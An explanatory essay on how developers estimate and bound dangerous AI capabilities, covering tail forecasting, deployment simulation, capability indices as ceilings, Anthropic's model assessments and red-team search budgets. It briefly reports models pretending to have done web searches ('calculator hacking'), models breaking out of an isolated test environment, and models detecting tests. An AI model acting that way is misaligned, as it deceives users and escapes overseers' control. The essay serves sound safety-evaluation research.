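The tester may never have seen a harmful response, but can still forecast that among 100,000 prompts there will be one that produces a harmful response more than a third of the time. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is straight.

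To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They then compared forecasts from small samples with the worst prompt in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the small sample had 900 prompts and the large one 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

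This is impressive for such small samples, but most of the tests measured the probability of one particular sentence containing the instructions, and a model could give the same instructions in many other ways. The large samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, while real use can exceed a real test by a much larger factor. The models had also learned to refuse such requests, so a low elicitation probability may mean that a model refuses reliably, and is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

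Any prediction beyond the tested prompts depends on the tail of the distribution keeping its shape. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide this into two assumptions: that the line stays straight, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. They show how the second assumption can fail, using a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. An optimisation program had tailored 0.32% of the prompts to break that model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case a line through its worst results would describe only the ordinary prompts. A set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

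Schwarzer and Niekum designed that game to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on prompts from real users. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They suggest training models so that the tail becomes easier to predict. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60, but they have tried it only on models that are small by current standards.

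*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though from an easier test. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the set consists of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If the split was random, almost every query in the 70% would have had a paraphrase in the 30%, so the forecasts were barely tested on new kinds of queries.

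Another way to estimate the probability of rare events is to work in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce absurdly long or repetitive answers. They try a batch of random prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, generate variations on them, and repeat. Suppose each of three stages keeps the top 10%, and 20% of the final batch produces answers long or repetitive enough to count. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method can produce estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from a mathematical rule for picking word fragments, so the researchers present the results as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see such answers.

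### Whether the tests resemble real use

Forecasting a tail compensates for having too few trials, but not for drawing them from the wrong set of tasks. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a test run with no failures puts no limit on what happens in real use. All of the harmful tasks could be of a kind that almost never appears in the tests but makes up most of what users ask.

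One possible link is a limit on how different the two can be. If no task is more than w times as common in real use as in the test pool, then

*rate in real use ≤ w × rate in the pool.*

With 3,000 clean trials and w = 10, the bound on real use is 1% instead of 0.1%. If people use the model for even one kind of task missing from the pool, w is infinite and there is no bound.

Public AI safety tests don't closely resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This may not be a fault, because the tests were meant to imitate attackers, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

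The best current attempt to sample from real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. By June 2026, OpenAI had started using the method alongside its other pre-release checks, according to its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

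Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also found that the method would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and pretended to have done a search. This is the best argument for sampling rather than relying on a threat list, because hardly anyone would have thought to list calculator hacking. Models are also less likely to notice they are being tested when the tests use real conversations. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but classified simulated conversations much as it did real ones.

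The predictions of actual rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the model on which OpenAI tested its forecasts most strictly, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove. The main forecasts also cover only part of what people do with the models, because they leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface.

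#### When use follows ability

Even a perfect sample of last month's requests may be a poor guide to next month's. Strigini noted that the self-driving car calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (mailing-list discussion, quoted by Derek Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). This assumption is fairly safe for cars, since a better driving system doesn't give people many new places to go. It is much less safe for a general-purpose model, because people bring it the tasks they find it does well.

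Few people will ask a model to find flaws in router software if it never finds any. Once a new model can, and people hear about it, such requests might become a thousand times as common. In the formula w is then 1,000, and three million clean trials bound the rate at only one in a thousand. An attacker who searches for whatever works could make w far higher. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may take models into new settings and that their study did not cover such shifts. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from a series of closely related models, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

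#### When the harm is in rare tasks

Sampling from ordinary use has a more basic weakness as a test of capability. The rate it measures combines how often people ask for something with how often the model succeeds when they do. Suppose one request in ten million comes from someone designing a weapon, and the model helps every time. A random sample of a million requests has about a 90% chance of containing no such request. In that case the test would find no sign of the ability, although the model has it in full and would help about 100 times over a billion requests.

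Testers can deal with this by drawing extra samples from the dangerous kinds of request and then adjusting for their rarity, as Williams and colleagues propose. If they draw 3,000 requests for help with weapons and the model fails all of them, they can bound its success rate on that kind of request at 0.1%, no matter how rare such requests are. But someone still has to decide which kinds of request are dangerous, which means writing a threat list. Sampling can then estimate the model's success rate for each entry on the list, but it doesn't make the list more complete. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test.

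### What a score assumes about ability

Testers who sample tasks from a pool need no theory of the model if they only make claims about its success rate on that pool, with the wording and settings they used. They usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the model is bad at planning attacks. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who draws such a conclusion from a score is relying on a theory of capability, often without saying so.

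The simplest and most common theory, which dates from early twentieth-century tests of people, treats a score as true ability plus random error, so that averaging over many questions cancels the error. Jo and Wilson argue that this fails for AI models because much of their error is systematic. A change in wording, in the surrounding conversation or in the model's settings can move results in one direction across a whole test. Even if testers choose questions at random, they usually give each one a single wording, and the same few people write them all. If a model handles a format badly, even three hundred clean trials in that format may reflect the format rather than the model's ability.

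More elaborate theories split ability into separate skills, and a finding that a model lacks one skill depends partly on which skills the tester's theory includes. Jo and Wilson applied two such theories to the same answers from seven open models. Under one, poor film recommendations had to count as evidence of weak social reasoning. The other also included knowledge of the world, so a lack of that knowledge could partly explain the poor recommendations, and the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning.

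Averages are especially misleading as support for claims that a model can't do something, because a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under even one set of conditions. A model that always solves a problem when the request is worded one way, and never when it is worded in 49 other ways, would average 2% on wordings chosen at random from the 50. It still has the capability, and anyone who learns the right wording can use it.

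### Restricting use to match the tests

A company that can't make its tests resemble real use can try to limit use to conditions like those it tested. Developers of self-driving cars do this when they let a car drive itself only in certain conditions, such as on mapped city streets in good weather. Kalra and Paddock calculated their mileages for cars that can drive anywhere, but note that the same statistics work for more limited cars if they are compared with human drivers in the same conditions.

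Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to turn doctors' dictated notes into letters. The hospital can draw 3,000 notes at random from last year's records and check the letters the model produces. If none contains a dangerous error, the hospital can bound the rate of such errors at 0.1%. Next year's notes will probably be much like last year's. It doesn't matter whether the model could also design a virus, because nobody can ask it to. Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers have been able to match tests to actual use in realistic industrial conditions, and that later experience confirmed their predictions.

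Restricting use does not reduce the number of trials that a given bound requires, although a small service can tolerate a higher rate because it handles fewer requests. It also changes the claim, since the hospital has evidence that its letter-writing service is safe but no inability argument for the model itself. That evidence no longer applies if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights.

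The restriction also has to hold. If a share ε of the requests that reach the model come from outside the tested pool, and in the worst case all of them cause harm, the bound becomes

*rate in real use ≤ 3/n + ε.*

With three million clean trials and one stray request in a thousand, the bound is about one in a thousand, and further trials would hardly lower it. The company would do better to reduce ε, but that requires testing the restriction against people trying to get around it. An AI agent may itself get around the restriction, as OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they broke out of an isolated test environment. A general-purpose assistant is even harder to restrict because its customers pay for a model that will attempt whatever they ask.

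## Using general capability as a ceiling

A developer that can't restrict how people use a general-purpose model can compare it with a stronger model that testers already know well. Suppose biologists spent weeks trying to get help with a new kind of weapon from the strongest model available and concluded that it wasn't very useful. A new model that is weaker overall should be no more useful. The stronger model is then a *capability ceiling*, an upper limit, supported by argument, on what the weaker one can do.

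Using general capability as a ceiling takes little extra work, because developers already run general benchmarks on every new model, and most of those benchmarks need no human participants. It may also cover abilities that nobody has tested. If all abilities rise and fall together, a low general score implies a limit on even the abilities missing from every threat list and task sample.

AI models' abilities tend to rise together. When a company releases a better model, it is usually better at mathematics, programming and science. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman similarly noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

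### Putting many tests on one scale

To say that one model is weaker overall than another, a developer needs a *general-capability index*, a single number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks.

The index estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. A simple average of scores wouldn't work, because models are tested on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. If model A has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger. That helps to show whether benchmark 3 is harder than benchmark 1, although neither model was tested on both.

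The formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is

*predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),*

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope, which controls how quickly scores improve as models get stronger. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score about 73%, and one with 170 about 88%.

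The original method fits C, D and α by minimizing the squared error between the predicted and real scores. For the main index, Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each number.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included.

### What the common factor leaves out

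Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, which indicates how well one number can describe a model. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, with individual correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96.

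These correlations probably overstate how well the index would rank two models a company wants to compare today. Each benchmark is one of the inputs to the index, which pushes the correlation up. Epoch also warns that a wide range of release dates has the same effect. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, but the order of two models released a few months apart may depend on the test.

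Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, as one would expect of general capability.

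A second combination barely stood out from random noise. Models that scored highly on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

Epoch describes two worlds that would both produce such a strong common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all the work at once.

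Benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but a ceiling is far safer in the deep world, where nobody can build a model that is weak overall but brilliant at designing viruses. In the contingent world, abilities rise together only because developers happen to work on all of them, so somebody could raise a single dangerous skill by paying for work on that skill alone. Epoch sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training might also improve models at other tasks.

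### How often a weaker model wins

Even a very good index will sometimes put two models in the wrong order on a particular ability. Suppose a dangerous ability has a correlation of 0.9 with the index, and measure both in standard deviations, a unit of how widely models spread out. Then

*ability = 0.9 × index + residual,*

where the residual is whatever the index misses. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

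Suppose the new model scores half a standard deviation below the reference model on the index. Its expected score on the dangerous ability is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 standard deviations lower. But each model has its own residual, and the difference between the two residuals has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.44, or about 0.62. The new model is better at the dangerous ability if this difference exceeds 0.45 in its favour, which happens about 23% of the time if residuals follow a bell curve.

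A ceiling has to hold for many abilities at once. If the weaker model has a 23% chance of beating the stronger one on each of 20 abilities, and the residuals are independent, the chance that it wins on at least one is 1 − 0.77²⁰, or about 99.5%.

| Gap on the index, in standard deviations | Chance of winning on one ability | Chance of winning on at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 99.5% |
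| 1 | 7% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

The figures for 20 abilities are too high if the residuals are positively correlated, as they might be for several kinds of hacking. But the 0.9 correlation may also be too high. If the common factor accounts for only half of the variation, the typical correlation is nearer 0.7, and the weaker model wins on a single ability about 36% of the time at the smallest gap in the table.

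A defender of ceilings can reply that a model can beat the reference model without being dangerous. If the reference is a full standard deviation below the dangerous level on all 20 abilities, the chance that the new model reaches that level on any of them is about 17% at the smallest gap. If the reference is two standard deviations below, the chance is under 0.1%. So the argument can be very strong, provided the new model is far behind the reference or the reference is far from dangerous.

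But developers would have to know those distances. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* distinguishes claims about order, which can survive fairly loose measurement, from claims about distance, which need much tighter measurement. The claim that one model is weaker than another is about order, but the claim that it is weaker by enough is about distance, and points on an index don't convert into distances on a dangerous ability at any fixed rate.

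### Rules for developers far behind the frontier

The evaluation group METR has written a policy template that relies on large distances. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for companies whose models are well behind the best. Such a company can treat a model as safe, at least as regards catastrophes, if it meets three conditions:

- It is below a *general capability threshold*, meaning that it scores under a set mark on every one of a list of general benchmarks. The examples include exam questions, mathematics and programming.
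- It is below the *pre-hazard thresholds*, which work in the same way but use cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If a model fails any of these, the company must test it much more thoroughly and add safeguards to match the results. The template leaves the marks blank, but calls for general marks conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024, and pre-hazard marks significantly below the scores of both those models and human experts. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 57.4%, so a company would have to choose a mark well below 57.4%.

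To avoid the full tests, a model has to stay below the mark on every benchmark, so a single high score triggers them. An index could hide that score among many low ones. Memorised answers usually make benchmarks misleading, but they do little harm here because they make a model look stronger and so trigger the full tests sooner. A bigger worry is that a company that wants to avoid those tests has a reason not to try hard for good scores. METR asks for serious elicitation if the benchmarks include agentic tasks.

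The template doesn't require a new model to be far behind the reference models, because the best models of early 2024 were far less capable than current models. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) scores 162.

METR also allows companies nearer the frontier to use a form of the argument. They can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has already been through the full tests. Anthropic used this kind of argument in May 2026 for two models that were much closer in general capability.

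### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 a few weeks after testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in depth. The biological weapons tests included expert red teaming and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

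For Opus 4.8, Anthropic skipped the expert red teaming and the uplift trials and ran only automated tests. It judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview and repeated the earlier conclusion that the model would be of limited help to people who couldn't already develop such weapons, though Anthropic was uncertain how much it might speed up people who could.

Anthropic took a similar approach for chemical weapons, doing no dedicated red teaming and relying on its findings for Mythos Preview. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry. It also said that its conclusions about Mythos Preview on automating AI research "carry over directly". It ran no new staff survey, but it had some new evidence because staff had been using Opus 4.8 in their daily work, and it published five examples of the model's failures.

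Anthropic cited the index in its comparison for AI research, but for biology it looked mainly at tests in that field. The models ranked in the expected order on most of those tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Long virology exercise, first of two | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening, pathogens out of ten | 7 | 0 |
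| Predicting RNA function, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Predicting RNA function, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best RNA design | 10.06 | 11.22 |

Anthropic published 21 automated biology scores for the two models, and Opus 4.8 was lower on 16, equal on three and higher on two. It was also ahead on one of nine more general life-science tests. Both win rates are below the 23% in the worked example, which suggests that the gap between the models was larger than half a standard deviation or that these tests follow general capability unusually closely. But many of the 21 scores come from parts of the same exercise, so there are far fewer than 21 independent comparisons.

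#### The two results that broke the order

Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview's zero on the screening test was probably a marking error is plausible. But if it is right, Mythos Preview has no valid score on this test to use as a ceiling for Opus 4.8. This mattered little in practice, because the test concerns known weapons, for which Anthropic relies on safeguards anyway.

The RNA result matters more because Anthropic uses that test to assess capability for novel weapons. A model's prediction score is the correlation between its ranking of the sequences and the true ranking. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic argued that somebody designing sequences would make only the most promising ones, so the ranking of the best candidates is what matters. Opus 4.8 did no better than chance at ranking the top 5%.

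This point is sensible, and the design scores support it, because Mythos Preview also designed better sequences. However, Anthropic added the analysis of the top 5% after the original measure had produced an awkward result. On that measure, Opus 4.8 had passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability and beaten the 90th percentile of human participants. A developer that can choose a new measure whenever models don't rank in the expected order can usually find one on which they do.

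Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, also did better than Opus 4.8 at designing RNA sequences. That makes Opus 4.8 look less dangerous, but it's further evidence that a model can improve overall while getting worse at something specific.

#### What the skipped tests would have measured

More fundamentally, the automated tests hardly measured the weaknesses that had kept Mythos Preview below the threshold, which were in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. These weaknesses show up best when experts work with a model on a long problem, but Anthropic skipped this step. In one automated test, models did worse when they had a more open-ended choice of training data, and Anthropic took this as a sign that models still had difficulty with strategic reasoning.

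Anthropic had reasons to think the shortcut was safe. Opus 4.8 scored lower on most tests, and early results from new tests for novel weapons made the company somewhat more confident. Still, lower scores on other tasks supported the conclusion only if performance on those tasks correlates with strategic judgment. A short round of expert red teaming would have checked the conclusion directly.

The comparison was of ability, but risk also depends on who can use the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but released Opus 4.8 to the public. It recognised this difference in its assessment of misaligned behaviour by adding two routes to harm that it hadn't considered for Mythos Preview: a model undermining research at other AI companies, and one undermining decisions in major governments.

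### Specialised training as a way round the ceiling

A general capability score is not a ceiling on what a model trained for one purpose can do. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, for example, the model has to predict which versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Anthropic compares the results with those of ESM-2, a program trained only on protein sequences, which can't answer a question in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, did worse than ESM-2. A ceiling based on general capability would wrongly place ESM-2 far below Haiku 4.5 on this test.

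METR's third condition deals with this by excluding models with special biological training. The condition works well when a company is describing its own training, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't promise what others will do with them. Someone could train the model further on biological data, and its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge might barely change. A ceiling for such a model would have to cover every model that people could cheaply make from it.

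The choice of benchmarks can cause a similar problem. When Epoch wanted to compare models' cyber abilities, it found that its general index used almost no cybersecurity benchmarks and had to add 34 of them. Anyone who used the general index as a ceiling on hacking ability was therefore inferring that ceiling almost entirely from other skills.

#### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, two Anthropic models with similar general ability differed in cyber ability. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks, scored slightly higher on the company's general index than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The two were nearly equal at finding software flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

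| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index (95% interval) | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Open-source software: targets with at least partial success | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete attacks | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox browser: complete attacks | 52.4% of trials | 88.4% of trials |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 33.7% | 47.0% |

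If Anthropic had tested Opus 5 thoroughly for cyberattacks and treated the results as a ceiling for Mythos 5, it would have badly underestimated Mythos 5. The general index would have supported that ceiling, since Mythos 5 has the lower score. The gap continued with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

The models rank differently again on other cyber tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended simulated networks. On a simulated industrial control system, only Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three, had ever completed the attack, in three of ten attempts. So even a separate index for cyber ability would leave out differences that could matter to someone defending a power station.

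In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better, so Anthropic could not use those tests to show that it was weaker. Anthropic still ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5, largely because of weaknesses in how it worked, such as spending hours on unnecessary checks. Anthropic again skipped expert red teaming and uplift trials.

In the published example, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 took the test once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 took it twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second.

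Three runs are very weak evidence for ranking the models. If each model had an even chance of finishing the task, one in eight sets of three runs would produce this exact result. The test did at least measure the long, open-ended work that Anthropic thinks novel weapons would take, which the automated tests mostly don't measure. But a person supervising Opus 5 might be able to tell it to stop checking and get on with the designs, so this weakness might matter less to a well-resourced team than it did in an unattended test.

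### Errors in the verdict on the reference model

A ceiling is also only as good as the verdict on the reference model. If the new model is over a dangerous threshold, then either the reference model is over it too or the new model is better than the reference at the relevant ability. So

*P(new model over) ≤ P(reference over) + P(new model beats reference).*

Adding a 5% chance that testers misjudged the reference model to the 23% chance from the worked example gives a bound of 28%. Running more benchmarks on the new model can reduce the 23%, but not the 5%.

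That first term may be largest for the models developers most want to use as references, because the strongest model is usually closest to the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. Weeks later, it carried that conclusion over to Opus 4.8.

Several releases can depend on one verdict, so an error in it can affect them all. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as another model that did not advance its frontier. If a developer later finds a flaw in its tests of the reference model, it has to reconsider every model it ranked below it. Anthropic had called the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, partly by comparison with stronger models, but in 2026 it raised this to "low" by the time of Mythos 5.1, after incidents in cybersecurity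 tests.

### Too few hard tests at the top

An index needs benchmarks that are difficult for the strongest models. With a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts that models with capabilities of 160 and 165 will score 50% and 62% on a benchmark of difficulty 160. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, it predicts scores of 95% and 97%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. Its version of the index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

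The uncertainty affected estimates of how quickly models were improving. Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on which of three models was used as the dividing point.

Anthropic made this calculation to see whether AI was already speeding up its own research. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the advances behind Mythos Preview came from human researchers. The ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, so Mythos Preview was probably a real departure from the earlier trend. But a developer relying on a ceiling has to know how far apart two models are, and here the estimates of progress differed by more than a factor of two.

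Anthropic had even less data for Opus 4.8, with 11 benchmarks instead of the 25 it had used for earlier releases. The resulting 2.8-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the margin of error of about four points either way that Anthropic later reported for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Part of that error would cancel out in a comparison, because both models have scores on the same 11 benchmarks, so their order is more certain than their individual scores. But the index showed little of how much the gap varied between tests. On one test of finding known software flaws, Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.8% of the time and Mythos Preview 83.1%. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced complete attacks in 8.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

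Benchmarks that are too easy can also make a dangerous model look no more capable than a safer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One reason was that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Another was that many of the benchmarks were so easy for both models that their scores hardly distinguished the two.

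Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including new and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. A developer who had only the older benchmarks and had already found GPT-5.5 safe enough to release could have concluded that Mythos Preview was no more dangerous.

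## Searching up to a stated level of effort

A developer with no well-tested stronger model to use as a ceiling can have people search for dangerous abilities directly. Suppose five experienced hackers spend three months trying to break into a copy of a bank's payment system with a new model's help, and the model is no use. This doesn't show that the model couldn't help anybody, but criminals also have limited time, money and skill. If no realistic criminal would search as hard as the five experts did, the model probably won't help one either.

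Safes get their ratings in much the same way. In the American system, a TL-30 rating means that the safe's door withstood expert testers with ordinary hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. The rating is useful to a jeweller whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes, even though it doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe.

This kind of search doesn't need a list of abilities. The testers do need a goal, such as getting into the payment system. But they can pursue it any way they like, and they may find an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

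### What goes into a search budget

A *search budget*, the E in a negative claim, has five parts, shown here with invented figures.

| Part | Example | What too little of it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,000 tries at each task | An ability that shows up rarely |
| Tokens | 50 million for each attempt | An ability that takes long, patient work |
| Expert time | Five specialists for three months | An ability that needs good prompts or software |
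| Training computing | Enough to fine-tune the model on 10,000 examples | An ability that a little training would bring out |
| Access | The weights, with safeguards off and the internet open | An ability that depends on a missing tool |

More of one kind of effort often can't make up for a shortage of another. A thousand short attempts may all fail at a task that takes a model two days. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes which tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

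An unsuccessful search shows that a team with a particular level of skill and budget did not find the ability. To conclude that the model is safe, a developer also needs the premise that the testers are at least as good at finding the ability as anyone who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet this condition in principle, but they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or failed to bring out models' full abilities.

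### How many attempts are enough

With p again standing for the model's success rate on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k.*

The table shows how often a test would reveal an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts in the test | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

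An eight-attempt test would therefore almost always miss it. Even if all eight attempts fail, the success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

Testers who make only as many attempts as the attackers are still taking a sizeable risk, because the attackers may get lucky where the testers didn't. Suppose the testers make K attempts and the attackers later make m attempts by the same method. The chance that the testers find nothing and the attackers then succeed is

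*(1 − p)^K × [1 − (1 − p)^m].*

This is small if p is very low, because the attackers will probably fail too, or if p is high, because the testers will probably notice. It is largest somewhere in between.

| Attackers' attempts compared with the testers' | Worst-case chance that testers miss the ability and attackers find it |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 72% |
| The same number | 25% |
| A tenth as many | 3.5% |
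| A hundredth as many | 0.4% |

These figures hold whatever p is, so testers who search a hundred times as hard as the attackers have good evidence even if they know nothing about how the model works. But m has to include every attacker's attempts, since a single success may be enough to cause the harm. If a hundred gangs each make a hundredth as many attempts as the testers, their total equals the testers' total, and the worst case goes back up to 25%. Each attacker can make only so many attempts, but a developer who releases a model to the public has little control over how many attackers there are.

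### Repeating one method and trying others

The calculation assumes that the attackers use the testers' method, and p may be very different if they use another. A model might never produce a working attack when a tester just asks for one, but succeed in half its attempts when it can run its code in a debugger and see where the code crashes. Three thousand failures without the debugger would set no limit on the success rate with it.

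Suppose testers can think of 30 ways to set up the model. The model succeeds half the time with one of them and never with the other 29. If the testers make five attempts with each setup, or 150 in all, they have a 97% chance of finding the ability. If they choose one setup at random and make 3,000 attempts with it, they have a 3% chance, because most of the setups never work.

On the other hand, if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts under every setup, the 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of finding the ability and the 150 only a 14% chance. Testers don't know in advance which situation they're in. A reasonable plan is to try many methods briefly and then use most of the remaining attempts on the ones that come closest to working. If a report gives only the total number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the testers did this.

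Further training is another method, and a powerful one, but it has limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have examples they can use to fine-tune a model to find known kinds of security flaw, but none for kinds that no human has discovered.

The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success may rise over time. A tester who spends a month changing the approach after each failure imitates a real attack much more closely than one who runs the same script 3,000 times.

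### How tests fall behind as models improve

A search also has to keep up with AI models as they change. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes mathematically what happens when it doesn't. The paper places all dangers on a single severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. An AI system has a true level on this scale, which nobody can see. Testers run tests aimed at different levels and estimate the true level as the highest at which a test has detected danger. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the paper assumes that tests give no false alarms.

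How far it falls short depends on the *test sensitivity*, the rate at which tests detect danger at each level. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the estimate is more than g below the true level is

*e^(−kg),*

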